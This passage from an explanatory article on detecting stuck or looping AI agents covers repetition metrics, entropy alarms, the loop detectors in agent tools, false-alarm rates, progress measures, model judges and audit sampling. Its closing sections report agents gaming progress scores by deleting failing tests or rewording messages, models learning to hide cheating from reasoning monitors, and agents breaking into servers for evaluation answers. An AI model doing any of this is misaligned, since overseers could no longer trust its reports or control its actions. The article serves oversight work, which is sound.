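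`issue 17, open, fetched <time>, request <id>`

The rule again flags 360 steps. OpenClaw's loop guard does something similar for shell commands, ignoring a command's duration, process number, session number and working directory.

The same approach works when the tracker returns each issue with its comments, and Run B's own comments therefore keep changing the observation. The operator can remove comments posted from the agent's account before comparing observations. A user's answer would still change the observation, so the rule would correctly treat that visit as new.

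Canonicalizing too much causes false alarms. If the software replaces every number, "3 tests failed" and "1 test failed" become identical, and an agent that is fixing a program appears stuck. An older copy of the OpenHands code has this problem because it treats two command results as equal if they have the same command and exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure), without comparing the output. An agent that checked a download four times and saw 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% could count as stuck.

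According to the current OpenHands documentation, its detector compares the content of observations, ignoring timestamps and event numbers, and counts two actions as matching only if the agent's stated thoughts match. An agent that writes a new justification before each identical call would therefore escape detection.

### Searching for cycles of any length

Matching individual steps shows that something has recurred, but not that the agent is going around in a circle. To find a cycle, software can compare the log with a copy of itself shifted by *p* steps. If *x_t* is the signature of step *t* and the log has *T* steps, the share of matches is

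r(p) = (number of steps t > p with x_t = x_{t−p}) / (T − p)

For Run B, r(40) is 1, which shows the loop and its length. For Run A, r(p) is 0 for every shift. Trying every shift of a 400-step log takes about 80,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. For a much longer log, the software can keep a table of when each signature last appeared and count the gaps between appearances.

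The search works only if the software keeps enough history. OpenClaw's guard keeps 30 tool calls by default, so its history never contains a step of Run B and that step's repeat at the same time.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions recurred in the same trial. Success was lower where more trials contained loops (correlation −0.69). This definition is based only on actions, so it also includes useful routines, such as opening a drawer, looking inside and closing it.

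*TIDE* (2026) measures repetition by tracking the state of the agent's environment. A cycle occurs when the agent returns to an earlier state or takes an action that changes nothing. One return may be sensible backtracking, so a cycle counts as a loop only if the agent repeats it immediately. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent in these repeats. If an agent on a grid moves right, left, right and left, the second pair of moves repeats the first, so the loop ratio is 50%.

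Across five environments, the loop ratio ranged from 10.4% to 63.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct but never exceeded 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low ratio did not guarantee success, because an agent can also fail without repeating itself.

This method suits puzzles and games, where the state is easy to read. In Run B, each comment changes the tracker, so no exact state recurs. The operator would have to choose a coarser definition of state, such as which issue the agent has open. At least 80% of Run B's steps would then count as looping.

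The search must also compare the arguments of each call. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, looked for recurring sequences of operations and acknowledged that this ignores whether the arguments differ. Both agents in the backlog example perform the same operation at every step, so Run A looks as repetitive as Run B if the search compares only operation names.

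### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An agent can repeat itself without repeating its words, and none of the measures so far can detect that reliably. One way to detect it is with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. A neural network produces the list, and its training gives passages with similar meanings similar numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

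cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical passages have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones usually score much lower. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

If Run B reworded its comments on every pass, exact matching would find no repeats, even though each new comment would be very similar to an earlier one. Run A's comments would also resemble one another because they all concern the same software, so a similarity threshold low enough to catch paraphrases may also flag ordinary work on similar tasks.

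Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, show that a count of distinct words can miss repetition in meaning. They had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal, and repeated this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The total vocabulary kept growing throughout, but the text from the last 500 rounds was at an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the text of the first ten rounds. Online discussions between people on matched topics covered a wider range of meaning.

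Sampling words more randomly did not produce more varied ideas. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At temperature 2, much of the text was probably incoherent, and an embedding model may give all incoherent text similar embeddings. Brief outside disturbances every 30 rounds did not reliably widen the conversations either. A single model continuing from its own output showed a similar pattern, so the narrowing does not require several models.

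These experiments set no topic, but a working agent is supposed to stay on one, so a small distance from the start can mean that it is doing what its operator asked. The distance is more useful for detecting when a research or writing agent has stopped exploring than for detecting when a repair agent is stuck.

Kong and colleagues also found that comparing separate runs can be misleading. When they used reinforcement learning to reward varied output, the runs became more different from one another. But when they read the transcripts, they found that each run had degenerated into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text.

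### The Vendi score

Pairwise similarities can be hard to interpret when a log has thousands of steps. The Vendi score combines them into one figure, roughly the number of different items in a collection. For *n* passages, let *K* be the table of all their pairwise similarities. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a table whose eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n add up to 1. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how the similarities group together, with each large eigenvalue corresponding to a group of similar passages. The score is

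Vendi = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

If all *n* passages are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. Two passages with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4, so the second passage adds less than half as much variety as an unrelated one would.

If the comments on different issues are unrelated, Run A's 400 comments have a Vendi score of 400 and Run B's have a score of 40. Dividing by the number of comments gives 1 and 0.1. The score detects paraphrased repetition that distinct-n misses, but the embedding model's mistakes can make it inaccurate. Doubling the number of passages also quadruples the number of similarities to compute, so for a long log an operator would probably calculate the score on a sample.

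In the conversations between models, the Vendi score divided by the number of passages fell by only 0.020 from the early to the late rounds. That is much smaller than the gap between people and models, since discussions between people scored 0.313 higher. An alarm based on such a small decline would be sensitive to noise.

### Entropy of an agent's actions

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If an agent's options have probabilities *p_1*, *p_2* and so on, then

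H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is 0 bits when the agent always makes the same choice, and 2.3 bits when it chooses each of five options equally often. Researchers apply the formula to agents in two ways. One uses the actions in the log, where *p_i* is the share of recent calls that went to tool *i*. The other uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of an action, so it measures how certain the model was of its choice.

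The table shows the first kind alongside the other measures. It assumes that comments on different issues have nothing in common and that the tracker gives the same reply on every visit.

| Measure | Run A, full log | Run B, full log | Either run, last 20 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-4 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Size after gzip | 200,000 bytes | 200,000 bytes | 10,000 bytes |
| Size after xz | 200,000 bytes | just over 20,000 bytes | 10,000 bytes |
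| Exact repeats | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| Best match at any shift | 0% | 100%, at 40 steps | 0% |
| Vendi score | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Entropy of tool names | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy of complete calls | 8.6 bits | 5.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

Most of these measures can distinguish the two runs from the full log, but none can from the last 20 steps alone. The amount of log covered can therefore matter more than the choice of measure. Entropy of tool names fails even on the full log because both agents always use the same tool.

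Researchers also disagree about whether high or low entropy is the warning sign. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) calculated the entropy of tool names over five-step windows and flagged a sudden rise as the start of a "meltdown". Its description of a meltdown includes looping over the same calls, but repeating one call brings the entropy to zero, so this alarm catches disorganized behavior and misses the simplest loops. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to the models' more ambitious strategies. Some of those alarms may have been false, since an ambitious strategy can also require many different tools.

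Entropy, measured from token probabilities, tends to fall when an agent is in a loop. *TIDE* found that models were much more certain of their actions inside loops than outside them. But low entropy can also mean that an agent has learned what to do. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, an alarm based on low entropy alone would have gone off falsely on several healthy training runs. Entropy dipped to 0.095 in one run while the agent was winning, and reached 0.04 in another just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

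The researchers therefore required another warning sign besides low entropy. The combined alarm caught all three collapses they tested it on and raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. In one collapse, the share of actions that repeated the previous one rose from 21% to 93%, while invalid actions became rarer than in a healthy agent, so an error-rate chart would have shown an improvement.

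Entropy can also stay high in an agent that has stopped responding to its situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents whose reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the input. If *X* is the input and *Z* the reasoning, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The first part, mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. If an agent picks at random from ten empty phrases regardless of the input, all of its entropy is in the second part, but total entropy and distinct-n still count this as variety. To detect this, a monitor has to check whether different inputs lead to different reasoning.

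### An early warning from falling entropy

The measures based on repeated text or actions can detect a loop only after something has recurred. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues (a different group from the Duan and colleagues who built LoopBench) looked for an earlier sign in agents that work through a command line. They calculated the entropy of each action from the model's token probabilities. The entropy drifted away from its normal range tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself, as the agent became steadily more certain of its actions.

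To detect the drift, they used the Mann–Whitney test to compare a sliding window of recent actions with a baseline from behavior without loops. The test checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in the other. It uses only the order of the values, so one extreme value can't dominate the result. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the recent value is higher. If nothing has changed, *U* should be about half the total number of pairs.

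Suppose the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the baseline entropies are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The recent value is higher in only one of the twelve pairs, 0.5 and 0.4, so *U* is 1, compared with an expected value of 6. There are 35 equally likely ways to choose which three of the seven ranked values are recent, and only two give a *U* of 1 or less, so a result this low would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

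That probability is too optimistic for an agent's log. The test assumes independent values, but an agent's successive actions usually resemble one another. A monitor also repeats the test as the window moves, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is still a useful score, but an operator should set the alarm level by testing it on healthy runs.

The researchers tested two responses to a warning. One was to raise the temperature so that the agent's actions would become more varied. The other was to replace the agent's history with a summary. Both lowered the loop rate:

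| Model | No response | Adjusted temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adjusting the temperature reduced loops more than summaries did for both models, by 14% and 40% in relative terms. But Duan, Shieh and colleagues favor summaries as the more stable method because summaries better preserved the stronger model's accuracy. Most loops remained with either method, and we can't tell from these rates alone whether the alarm missed them or the response failed to prevent them.

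The benefit of summaries seems to contradict the finding that context compression made Qwen3-8B loop about twice as often. Timing may explain the difference. In that study, the history was compressed whenever it reached a certain length. Here, it was summarized in response to the risk of a loop, when it may already have contained repetitive text that the model was likely to copy.

Whether a rise or a fall warns of a loop also depends on what the monitor measures. In chains of reasoning, LoopBench found a surge of uncertain words such as "Wait" before a loop. A threshold developed for one kind of output may therefore fail on another. Calculating entropy also requires token probabilities, which many providers of closed models don't share.

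### The detectors in OpenHands and Gemini CLI

Widely used agent software mostly uses simple rules to detect repetition. The OpenHands detector is on by default and can halt a run. Besides the patterns described earlier, it checks for repeated errors caused by a full context window, which the older OpenHands code defines as ten context compressions with nothing in between. That code also flags two alternating actions after three cycles, whereas the documented threshold is six.

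Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, detects loops using both rules and a model that reads the log. The detector is on by default, according to the Gemini CLI documentation. The first check looks for identical tool calls in a row. The documentation for Koda, another coding agent whose detector imitates Gemini CLI's, gives the threshold as five. A separate check for repeated text divides the output into fixed-size chunks and looks for ones that recur (Google, 2025). It skips code blocks, where repetition is normal.

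If a task goes on for many turns, Gemini CLI also uses a language model to check whether the agent is stuck. In early 2026, this check was raising false alarms on legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. In *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, the developer SandyTao520 (2026) attributed this mainly to the fact that the model was given only recent turns, without the user's request. Its instructions also didn't tell it to compare the arguments of each call, so edits to different files looked like one repeated action.

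The fix added the user's request to the checking model's input, along with an instruction to examine file names and other arguments. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increased the usual interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. An automated review flagged the added request as a security risk because its text could influence the verdict. The developer responded by clearly marking the request as the user's text.

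The old check might have flagged batch work like Run A, and the new version should handle it better. But the fix may make Run B harder to catch. If the checking model is given fewer than 40 recent steps, no issue appears twice in them, and the steps look appropriate because the user asked the agent to sort a backlog. To detect the repetition, the model would need a list of all the issues the agent had already visited.

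OpenClaw takes a narrower approach. According to its documentation, the general loop detector is rarely necessary with leading models, but a separate guard is normally on after the agent overflows its context window and compresses its history. The guard ends the run if the next three calls are identical and return identical results. The experiments on context compression showed that repetition is especially likely at this point.

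### Why most alarms can be false

As with the early warnings in chains of reasoning, most of a detector's alarms can be false simply because loops are rare. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 windows of agent activity, and 2% of them contain loops. It catches 95% of the loops and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy windows. The result is:

- 200 windows contain loops, and the monitor flags 190 of them.
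- 9,800 windows are healthy, and the monitor flags 490 of them.

Only 190 of the 680 alarms are real, or about 28%. In general, if π is the share of windows with loops, *d* the share of loops caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A similar problem occurs in a real application. George and colleagues, at IBM Research, built an agent system that answers questions about the stock market and labeled 1,575 of its runs. Only 57, or 3.6%, contained what they called a bad cycle. Comparing outputs by embedding similarity caught 52 of the 57 but also flagged 267 other runs, so only about 16% of the flagged runs contained a bad cycle. The false alarms came mainly from price data, because two companies' prices can produce very similar embeddings even when the numbers differ substantially.

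The search for recurring sequences of operations did somewhat better, with 30% of its alarms real. Using both methods worked best. The software first searched for recurring sequences, then checked the similarity of outputs only in the runs the search had flagged. This caught 86% of the bad cycles, and 62% of the alarms were real. The researchers chose the best thresholds on the same runs they used to report the results, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

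Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. But in the example with 10,000 windows, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of alarms to be real, even if the monitor still caught 95% of loops. In practice, a stricter threshold would miss more loops.

A second check is often more practical. Suppose a language model or a person reviews all 680 alarms, confirms 90% of the real loops and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 171 real loops and about 25 false alarms, so 87% of the confirmed alarms are real. The review covers less than 7% of the windows, so a slower or more expensive check is feasible.

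The second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If batch work causes errors in both, the second might wrongly confirm half of the false alarms instead of 5%, and only 41% of the confirmed alarms would be real. Gemini CLI's original design had this weakness, because a model without information about the task can misclassify varied calls to one tool as a loop, much as a simple count of tool names would.

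An operator can also wait to see whether an alarm persists. If false alarms were independent, a healthy agent would trigger three in a row only about one time in 8,000. But a long batch job may look repetitive in every window, so the real rate could be much higher. Waiting also costs more in a fast loop than in a steady one, so it helps to pair the slower content check with a spending limit that acts immediately.

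How certain an operator should be also depends on what the alarm does. If a fraction *q* of alarms are real, stopping the agent is worthwhile on average when

q × cost of letting a loop continue > (1 − q) × cost of stopping a healthy run

At 28%, halting the agent makes sense only if letting a loop run would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as interrupting useful work. A message asking the agent to reconsider disrupts the work far less than a halt, so it makes sense at lower certainty. According to Koda's documentation, Gemini CLI sends such a message first and stops the agent only if it detects a loop again. OpenClaw's general detector warns after 10 repeats by default and blocks the call after 20.

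## Measuring progress instead of novelty

Measures of repetition can show that an agent is repeating itself, but a good score doesn't show that it is making progress. Suppose a third agent, Run C, gets the same backlog of 400 issues but ignores it and makes 400 web searches, each on a different subject unrelated to the project. Run C would score about as well as Run A, with no exact repeats, a distinct-4 near 1 and 8.6 bits of entropy in its calls. An agent that filled its log with random characters would also pass most of these tests.

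Useful work can also look repetitive. In the earlier example, the exact-repeat rule flagged 38 of the 40 checks on a running job, although each check was reasonable.

Agents also often fail without repeating anything. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs of a customer-service agent, 596 of which failed. In most of the failures, the agent stopped early with a fluent reply and no error. Naagarajan and Streif scored each monitor by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A cycle detector scored 0.67, while counting steps scored 0.72.

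### The noisy TV

Researchers who train agents to explore ran into this problem decades ago. They reward agents for curiosity, originally measured as the error in an agent's prediction of what it would see next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the idea and its main flaw to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments. If *x_t* is what the agent sees at step *t* and *a_t* is its action, the reward is the surprise

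reward = −log p(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)

Novelty was a good guide in many of the games. One version of the curious agent scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although points were not part of its reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out games so that a curious player advances.

But an agent rewarded for surprise can earn reward without making progress if it can produce random events. The researchers demonstrated this in a maze containing a television that the agent controlled. If a TV shows random pictures, the next one is always a surprise. Similarly, each flip of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, even after a million flips. A corridor that the agent predicts with 99% confidence carries only about 0.01 bits, so the agent earns more reward by flipping the coin than by walking down the corridor.

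*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the trap as a confusion between uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which shrinks as the agent learns, and uncertainty from randomness, which never shrinks. An early remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that the agent gets no reward from the coin. This doesn't fix Run C, because an agent can learn steadily about a subject unrelated to its task.

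A later test shows that the amount an agent explores may be a poor measure of its progress. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a noisy TV to a grid of rooms. An agent with a novelty reward visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for an agent trained to reach a goal. But the TV reduced the novelty-rewarded agent's success rate by about 11%, slightly more than the other agent's 8%. Web search can act as a noisy TV for a language-model agent, since almost any new query returns new text.

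### Quantities that must fall

Computer scientists can prove that a program's loop will end by finding a whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero. If the number starts at 12, the loop can make at most 12 passes. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor turns 48 and 18 into 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The second number falls each time, so the method has to stop.

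An operator can use the same idea if a task has a natural count of what remains. In the backlog example, the number of issues without a comment falls from 400 to 0 in Run A, stops at 360 in Run B and stays at 400 in Run C. Unlike a proof, the count shows only that the agent has made progress up to now, not that it will continue to.

The number of failing tests sometimes has to rise before it can fall. Suppose a project has 8 failing tests because six of its modules use an outdated date library. The agent switches one module to a new library, which breaks the code that depends on that module, and 15 tests now fail. A monitor that halts the agent whenever failures increase would stop it right after a correct step.

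One solution is to track two numbers, the modules still on the old library and the failing tests, and compare the second only when the first is tied. The run might then go from (6, 8) to (5, 15), (5, 9) and (4, 13), with each pair ranking below the last. Termination proofs use such pairs because no sequence of them can fall forever. But the operator no longer knows the maximum number of steps, since the second number can rise by any amount when the first falls. Somebody also has to anticipate the agent's plan. It may be simpler to allow a fixed number of steps without a new low.

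Measuring the count can be slow. If a test suite takes ten minutes, running it after each of 100 steps adds almost 17 hours. The count also misses progress in understanding, such as when an agent spends 30 steps finding the cause of a bug and then fixes it in one.

### Partial credit for milestones

When a task has no such count, an operator can divide it into subgoals. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, did this for agents in nine kinds of tasks, including household simulations, games and websites. If a task has *K* subgoals *g_1* to *g_K*, the progress rate at step *t* is

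r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

where *f* is 1 if the state *s_i* satisfies subgoal *g_k*, and 0 otherwise. Putting a clean egg in a microwave has four subgoals: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

This measure had a correlation above 0.95 with human ratings of progress on every task tested. By this measure, most of the open models stopped advancing after about six steps, while GPT-4 kept advancing over 30 steps in two of the environments.

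The formula uses the best state so far, so the score never falls, even if the agent later undoes its work. The useful warning sign is therefore a long time since the last increase. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A score based on the final result would not have shown this. On feasible subgoals they never completed, MiniMax M3 spent an average of 64 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol spent 8.

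Good milestones take a lot of work. People spent more than 5,000 hours labeling which steps advanced which subgoals in this benchmark's 305 tasks, or over 16 hours per task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a less labor-intensive method, in which a language model checks the agent's run against written grading notes.

Milestones can also penalize an agent for taking an unexpected route. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals, but an operator usually can't simplify a real task this way. Weighting subgoals equally is another weakness, because an agent that has completed three out of four scores 75% even if the remaining one is the only hard one.

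### Comparing the state before and after

Software can also compare the files or databases at two points in a run, which catches edits that cancel out. In the livelock described earlier, where two agents undo each other's changes to a document, a counter may show 40 edits while the document is the same as it was an hour ago.

Comparing snapshots can also catch an agent that reports work it hasn't done. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the runs of a personal-assistant agent and paired each faulty run with a clean one. They scored each checker by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. When the fault was an attempted save that changed nothing, a checker that compared snapshots scored a perfect 1.00. Two language-model judges that read the full log scored −0.10 and −0.20 because they flagged the clean runs more often than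 the faulty ones.

Across all 13 kinds of faults, however, the snapshot checker scored only 0.08, because many faults leave evidence in the log but not in the final state. Snapshots also miss reading and analysis, so a research agent may appear idle until it writes its report. And the state can change without improving, as it does each time Run B posts another repeated comment to the issue tracker.

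### Having a model judge the run

A language model can read the whole log and judge whether the work advances the goal. In principle, this can catch everything the other methods miss, but the model's accuracy varies widely with the question and the evidence it receives.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent logs in which experts marked 841 errors, including repeated tool calls. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named both the type and the location of 18% of the errors in research tasks and 5% in programming tasks. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, which is a serious problem for agents that run for weeks.

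A better procedure helped more than a newer model. Sanayei and colleagues got 22% and 4% when they ran the benchmark's original judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 44% and 10% when they ran their own system, Sauron, with the same model. Sauron searches the log for evidence, checks each claim against its source, and reaches a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. In one example from their other tests, an agent's saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data it had retrieved gave $1,832.48. On the planted faults, Sauron caught 97% and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. On the real errors, it cost about $5.70 per log, roughly twice as much as the original judge.

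Finding the step that caused a run to fail is also difficult. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to find the first error that each of 170 failed runs never recovered from. They gave it a checklist of failure types, a list of rule violations, or both. In its best results, it found the exact step in 82.5% of runs on a benchmark with a median length of three steps, 36% on one with a median of 33, and 43% on one with a median of 36. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that, on a different set of runs, even a majority vote over 40 answers from one model was right only 29.6% of the time.

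Whether a step makes progress matters most for detecting loops. Wang and colleagues compared model judges with human labels using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.3 out of 100 at recognizing when a step completed a subgoal, close to the human score of 97.6. It scored only 74.7 at recognizing whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1 for people. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents each. A smaller model cost 5 cents per task but scored 52.8 on progress.

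A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. One judge called 99% of the customer-service runs failures. It was usually right because 90% of the runs had failed, but its confidence ranked failed and successful runs no better than chance. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a similar problem with a judge that read only the request and the final reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four kinds of hidden faults, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the replies were identical. When the same model checked each step, it caught all of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

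Judges can also mistake activity for progress. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes a test for judges that prefer the longer of two runs whether or not the extra steps add anything.

All four methods have trouble with open-ended work. A radio station has no count of remaining work and no final milestone, and its state changes with every broadcast. A judge could still apply a rule, such as requiring something new each hour, but a station could satisfy it by reading random encyclopedia entries. Requiring the program to be worth hearing is closer to the goal, but people will disagree about whether a segment meets that standard.

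### What hard limits do

A limit on steps, time or spending works without any judgment about the task. If a step costs at most 50 cents and the limit is 200 steps, a run can't waste more than $100. But an agent that reaches the limit may be one step from finishing or may have been stuck since the third step.

The limit also has to cover the entire cycle, including any outer program that restarts the agent. IAL-Scan, the tool that Hou and colleagues used to find the 68 unbounded loops mentioned earlier, maps each cycle that can repeat a costly action and checks whether a limit applies to all of it. In an NVIDIA assistant, for example, when the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no cap on retries. The tool also raised six false alarms, mostly because some limits were hard to trace in the code.

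Hou and colleagues excluded loops that can be detected only from the meaning of the agent's work, so the programs behind Runs A, B and C would all pass the scan if they had a 400-step limit.

### When progress becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to progress measures too. An agent can reduce the number of failing tests by deleting them and pass a repetition check by rewording its messages. A judge that relies on the agent's account of its work rewards a convincing report rather than progress. Sanayei and colleagues cite studies in which models earned higher scores by exploiting a judge's errors, and in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating.

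The risk of an agent gaming a progress score is greatest when the score is used to train it. If only an operator sees the score, the agent can't learn from it, but the operator can still end up selecting for gaming by repeatedly choosing the models and prompts with the best scores.

Using several measures of progress makes them harder to game. Suppose 12 of 400 tests fail and the agent deletes those 12. Failures drop to zero, but the number of passing tests stays at 388, whereas a real repair would raise it to 400. Comparing the test files would also reveal the deletion. This works only if the measures fail in different ways, since a false report could mislead two judges that both rely on it.

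Hidden checks, such as tests the agent never sees, prevent it from tailoring its work to the exact test. They need protection, though. Wang and colleagues point to a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into outside servers to get the answers to an evaluation. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes them.

People can also read a random sample of runs. If 5% of runs cheat in a way that a reader would recognize, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% cheat, the chance is 26%. The annotators in Barke and colleagues' study took 20 to 24 minutes per run, so reading 60 similar runs would take 20 to 24 hours.

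Operators can also use the sample to check the judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate with one agent may not hold for another, and recommends auditing runs selected at random with known probabilities. This lets an operator read suspicious runs more often without distorting the estimate. If the operator reads half of the flagged runs and one in 50 of the rest, each failure found among the unflagged runs represents about 50.

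### Dividing the work among the checks

Operators can apply these methods at different rates because some take much more compute or human time than others. Limits should apply to every step because they work even when every other check fails. Repetition checks take little enough compute to run on every log, while judges and human readers can review a selection of logs.

Suppose a company has 100 agent runs a day and its repetition check flags ten. It sends those ten and ten others chosen at random to a judge, which costs about $16 at 82 cents each. A person then reads three of the twenty, which takes about an hour. The random ten are essential because a run like Run C will never trigger the repetition check. If the task has a count of remaining work, the company can also check that count in every run and catch Run C within a few dozen steps. A radio station has no such count, so someone would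 first have to decide what a good hour of radio contains.
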